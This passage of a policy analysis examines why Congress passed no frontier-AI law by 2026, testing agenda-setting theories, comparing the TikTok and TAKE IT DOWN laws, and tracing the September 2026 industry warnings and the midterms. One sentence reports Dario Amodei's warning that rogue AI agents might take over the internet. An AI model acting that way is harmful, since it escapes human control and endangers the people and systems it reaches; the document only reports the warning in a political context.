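The influence did not run only from the White House to Congress, however. Hawley and Blumenthal published their licensing framework before Biden signed his order. The copy of Obernolte and Trahan's draft dated 2 June 2026 included independent verification of frontier developers, almost four months before the accord asked companies to hire outside auditors. Trump signed his testing order the same day, so the draft's sponsors could not have copied the signed version, though they may have known what was in earlier versions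 of the order.

Trump has asked Congress to write one part of his September policy, the name, into law. His order gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition of "super intelligence" for lawmakers and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI.

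## Why Congress passed no law on frontier AI

Most bills on any subject fail, but the lack of a frontier-AI statute needs explaining because Congress gave AI unusual attention. Committees held hearings for three years, the public grew more worried, and in September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked for more oversight, yet Congress still didn't vote on a statute.

### Three accounts of how attention becomes law

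The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. Experts may worry about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public. People then demand a quick solution, learn how much money or convenience they would have to give up, and gradually lose interest. On this account, Congress had to act soon after ChatGPT appeared or wait until another event alarmed the public.

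Attention to AI lasted longer than Downs's cycle would suggest. Members proposed more AI bills in 2024 than in 2023, and a second wave of alarm came in 2026, although fewer witnesses testified about AI in 2025 than in 2023. Downs expected interest in the environment to last longer than usual because pollution threatened almost everyone, and interest in AI may last for the same reason. He also noticed that institutions created during a burst of attention tend to outlive it, as the AI Safety Institute did.

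John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transportation. He described three "streams" that develop separately. In the problem stream, officials come to believe that a condition needs action. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes likely when someone joins all three during a "policy window", which usually closes quickly.

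On Kingdon's account, Congress had a problem to address in 2023 but no finished proposal. The two Senate licensing frameworks were only outlines, and senators turned just one into a bill, 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. By late 2026 members had several detailed bills, so on the same account, politics would explain the later failure.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short time, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, after a term from evolutionary biology. A small circle of officials and companies can control a subject while most people think well of it. The circle loses control when the subject's image worsens and opponents find a more sympathetic venue, such as a state legislature or another committee.

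Both things have happened with AI. Baumgartner and Jones would therefore expect Congress to resist growing pressure for some time and then perhaps pass a major law. Their account's weakness is that it fits both inaction and a sudden law, and does not predict when the change would come.

### Eight explanations to test

These accounts describe lawmaking in general. Critics and participants have offered more specific reasons why Congress passed no law on frontier AI, and each can be checked against the record.

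| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too many veto points and too little time | Bills with majority support fail because a few members object or leaders run out of floor time |
| Party control and the 2024 election | Bills stall where Republicans hold power and advance where Democrats do |
| Industry influence | Bills that companies want pass, and bills they oppose fail |
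| No agreement on which problem to solve | Congress legislates when members agree on one well-defined harm |
| Spread across committees | Bills that a single committee can handle do much better |
| Fear of losing to China | Members reject rules that would slow companies but accept those that would not |
| Executive action as a substitute | Members lose interest when a president acts and regain it when he stops |
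| The forums' delay and secrecy | Congress does better when it works in public and without forums |

### Technology laws that did pass

Congress passed two laws regulating online platforms during this period. Studying only these laws can be misleading, because bills that failed may have had the same advantages. The table also includes one failed bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children.

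| | TikTok divestiture law | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Kids Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Foreign aid package | Its own bill | Its own bill, joined with another on children's privacy |
| Coalition | Both parties' leaders on the House's China committee; Biden | Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar; Melania Trump; Meta, Google and other platforms | Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn; Biden; parents' groups; Microsoft and Snap |
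| Opposition | TikTok and many of its users; civil liberties groups; Trump, then a candidate | Digital rights groups worried about the removal of lawful posts | NetChoice; civil liberties groups; House Republican leaders |
| Main votes | House 360–58; Senate 79–18 | House 409–2; Senate by unanimous consent | Senate 91–3 |
| Time taken | 50 days | 11 months, over two Congresses | 29 months to pass the Senate, then lapsed |

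Under the TikTok law, the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill on 5 March 2024. Two days later, after a classified briefing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50–0. TikTok urged users to phone their representatives, but the House passed the bill 352–65 the following week.

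Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted to give ByteDance more time to sell TikTok. House leaders extended the deadline from about six months to nine, with a possible three more, and added the bill to a $95 billion package that included aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Senators who wanted the aid then had to accept the TikTok provisions. Biden signed the package on 24 April.

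Members of Congress had argued about TikTok for about four years before the 50 days began. Trump tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, but courts blocked him, and a broader bill by Mark Warner and John Thune stalled in 2023. The long debate gave members time to develop a usable bill in what Kingdon calls the policy stream.

Even so, the TikTok law passed both chambers that spring under the same rules and divided control that AI bills faced. Fear of China helped the case for regulation in this instance, because the law restricted a Chinese company. The sponsors also had a single target and a simple remedy, while a frontier-AI bill has to define dangerous models, choose who tests them and decide what happens after the tests.

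The TAKE IT DOWN Act addressed an equally specific harm, and its sponsors found a way around overlapping committee jurisdictions. The law creates a federal crime, which would normally be a matter for the Judiciary Committee. But Cruz and Klobuchar, who both sat on the Commerce Committee, wrote it as an amendment to the Communications Act, which that committee oversees.

Neither law is a good test of whether Congress would defy the American technology industry. TikTok lobbied hard and lost, but rivals such as Meta stood to gain from its removal. The largest platforms supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

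The children's bill divided the industry, and Biden and 91 senators supported it, but House Republican leaders, citing free speech, did not bring it to the floor in 2024. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) noted that efforts to pass such a bill had repeatedly stalled. The two successful bills had a president ready to sign them, a Speaker willing to schedule them and too few determined opponents in the Senate to stop them, whereas the children's bill lacked a willing Speaker. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a few leaders' preferences matter more than the size of a majority.

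A statute may also achieve little if the president dislikes it. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement after returning to office.

### The warnings of September 2026

The second surge began when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning of AI's threat to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 11 September, Solender (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* that a letter asked the Speaker to keep the House in session because AI required "urgent action".

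The next day, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed his general argument within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies. He also asked for government regulation and for common safety standards that companies would develop with help from democratic governments. Altman adopted the idea of evaluators and welcomed a federal framework, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law. Hassabis thought the direction was right and the details needed work.

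This was more specific than the show of hands at the first Insight Forum, but left Congress to settle most of the terms. David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they did not, their statements would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson thought the industry's fears of human extinction were overstated. According to Roll Call, he told companies to regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China.

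Johnson also defended Congress's preparation, citing the House task force's report of December 2024. He then said members could not yet turn its recommendations into a bill because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like" (Shutt, 2026, *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*). He explained that Congress lacked current information from inside the frontier laboratories. This lack of information is a reason to be careful about permanent rules, but it also supports a bill like Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's, which would require companies to give the government such information.

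Thune, the Senate majority leader, was more open to legislation. On the night of the executives' statements, he spoke with Klobuchar about the bill the two senators were negotiating, and he said Congress could guard against the most serious threats without losing the AI race. But he did not promise a vote. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. Several senators said their party's policy lunch on 15 September had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

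Democrats pressed harder. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called AI safety a serious issue, and 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Jeffries had also cited Lori Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing.

But Democrats did not agree on a bill either. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the Thune–Klobuchar negotiations, and she opposed letting a weak federal standard override state laws.

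The House left on 16 September, after less than two weeks in session since the start of August. Leaders sent members home a day early, which also avoided a vote on impeaching the defense secretary. The Senate stayed, but Republican John Kennedy thought a broad AI bill was impossible before the election and unlikely afterward. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he planned to ask for unanimous consent for his own shutdown bill.

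By 28 September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar considered their negotiations at a standstill. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

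Congress can move faster in an emergency. Warner said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The Associated Press recalled that Congress worked with a Republican president during the 2008 financial crisis, when Democrats controlled both chambers, and again during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they controlled the House. In both emergencies the damage was already visible and the president wanted legislation.

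### What voters asked for

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even with 56, Democrats would need four Republican votes for cloture.

Polls disagreed about how much AI had mattered, largely because they asked different questions:

- Before the election, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).
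- In exit polls, more than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their choice, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported.
- The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

These results are compatible because a voter can care most about prices and still count a planned data center, which might raise electricity bills, as a major reason to oppose a candidate. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and majorities in both parties' strongholds opposed having one nearby. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that Democrats who won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on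 data centers in their platforms. But Reason noted that Democrats who emphasized the subject in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not.

None of this amounts to a clear mandate for a frontier-AI statute. Testing models for dangerous abilities would not lower electricity bills or protect a town's water supply. Voters support safety rules when asked about them directly. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the country to establish guardrails for AI. But people give up nothing by saying so, and a senator cannot infer from such broad support which bill to vote for.

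### Would a new committee help?

AI falls under many committees. In the Senate, Commerce oversees NIST and its testing institute, Judiciary handles liability and copyright, and Rules handles elections.

On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper proposed one too in a 19 November letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to become majority leader. He wanted it to complement existing committees and have enough power and resources to follow the technology. He also asked the next leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day.

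Van Hollen preferred a joint House-Senate committee and wanted existing committees to oversee the industry more closely (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also promised to advance bills requiring independent evaluation of leading companies. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, suggested modeling a joint committee on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

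The main issue is whether a new committee could send bills to the floor. Most select and joint committees can only investigate and recommend. The House's China committee has no power to approve bills, but its leaders, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi, wrote the TikTok bill and took it to Energy and Commerce. A Senate AI committee could work the same way if the chairs of the regular committees cooperated.

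The atomic energy committee was an exception because it could approve legislation itself. Baumgartner and Jones use it as one of their main examples of a closed circle that can dominate a policy. Its members promoted nuclear power for years, and critics made more progress after other committees began to examine reactor safety. One powerful AI committee might write laws faster, but companies would have fewer people to persuade.

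Existing committee chairs have reason to resist giving up authority. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission complained that homeland security officials answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, and it asked Congress to concentrate oversight. Congress made some changes, but chairs kept much of their power.

### Weighing the explanations

By September 2026, public concern was high, several company leaders wanted regulation, and members of Congress had detailed bills, but they were still deadlocked. This counts against any explanation based on ignorance or lack of interest.

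The forums' delay and secrecy do little to explain why Congress passed no law. Congress debated the 2026 warnings in public, without forums, and passed no law then either. The strongest argument for blaming the forums is that they took time. If Schumer had asked the committees for bills in the summer of 2023, they might have finished some before the presidential election made Republicans less willing to compromise. But those bills would probably have supported research and voluntary standards, since senators had not agreed on binding requirements.

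Members of Congress also seem to have found executive action a poor substitute for legislation, since they kept writing bills after both Biden's order and Trump's accord. Trump and Johnson did cite existing powers and a planned White House meeting as reasons not to legislate. But Hawley, who was glad that the administration was testing some models informally, wanted a law to make sure the testing continued.

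Overlapping committee jurisdictions made AI legislation harder to pass but did not prevent it. Cantwell's committee approved ten AI bills in one day, and nine of them still never became law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that careful drafting can keep a bill in one committee. That would be harder for a full frontier-AI law that combined testing, criminal penalties, liability and export controls, so jurisdiction may matter more once leaders seriously try to pass one.

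Fear of losing to China better explains the rejection of a pause or strict licensing than the lack of any law. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. But Republicans blocked the 2024 bill to establish a voluntary testing institute, which would not have slowed American companies. Thune also thought that Congress could write safeguards without giving up the lead.

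The industry's influence is hard to isolate because companies wanted different things. The record does not support deference to the industry as a complete explanation, although Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, thought Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it". OpenAI and Microsoft backed the 2024 institute bill, but it did not pass, and the executives' warnings did not lead to a vote in 2026.

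Companies had a larger effect on the terms of the debate. Many insisted that a federal law override state laws, which helped keep the two parties from agreeing. Congress also never imposed costly requirements on the American technology industry in these years when the industry was united.

Veto points and lack of time made other obstacles worse. Ted Cruz and a few colleagues could keep the institute bill out of must-pass legislation in 2024 because leaders had no time for a separate vote. But no frontier-AI bill has failed on the Senate floor for lack of 60 votes. Members may have written weaker bills, or none, because they expected to fall short of 60, and the record would show little sign of this. The lack of time was partly a choice, since House leaders could have canceled the recess.

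Disagreement about which problem to address is one of the strongest explanations for why Congress passed no law in the first two years. Witnesses and senators talked about discrimination, elections, copyright, jobs, biological weapons and loss of control, and the roadmap included all of them. The two platform laws that passed each dealt with a single harm. By 2026, however, the main frontier bills all focused on catastrophic risks, so members who wanted a law were much closer to agreeing on the problem.

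Lawmakers still disagreed about who should test models, how much power officials should have and what would happen to state laws. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found them divided even within their own parties. Because this disagreement persisted during the second surge, it could still explain why Congress passed no law. But Congress has often passed major laws despite disagreement about important details when leaders decided that they had to produce something. Cruz and Klobuchar might have settled more of their differences if Johnson had promised a House vote or Trump had offered to sign a bill.

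Party control therefore explains much of the failure in 2025 and 2026. Republicans set the agenda in both chambers, their president opposed new restrictions, and their Speaker told companies to police themselves. The 2024 election had already made it easier for Republicans to abandon the modest bills of the lame-duck session. Party control explains less about 2023 and most of 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Biden wanted legislation. The Republican House would have been an obstacle, but Senate Democrats never sent it a frontier bill. Republicans have also written or co-sponsored several of the strictest proposals, including Hawley's testing bill and Celeste Maloy's SAFE AI Act draft.
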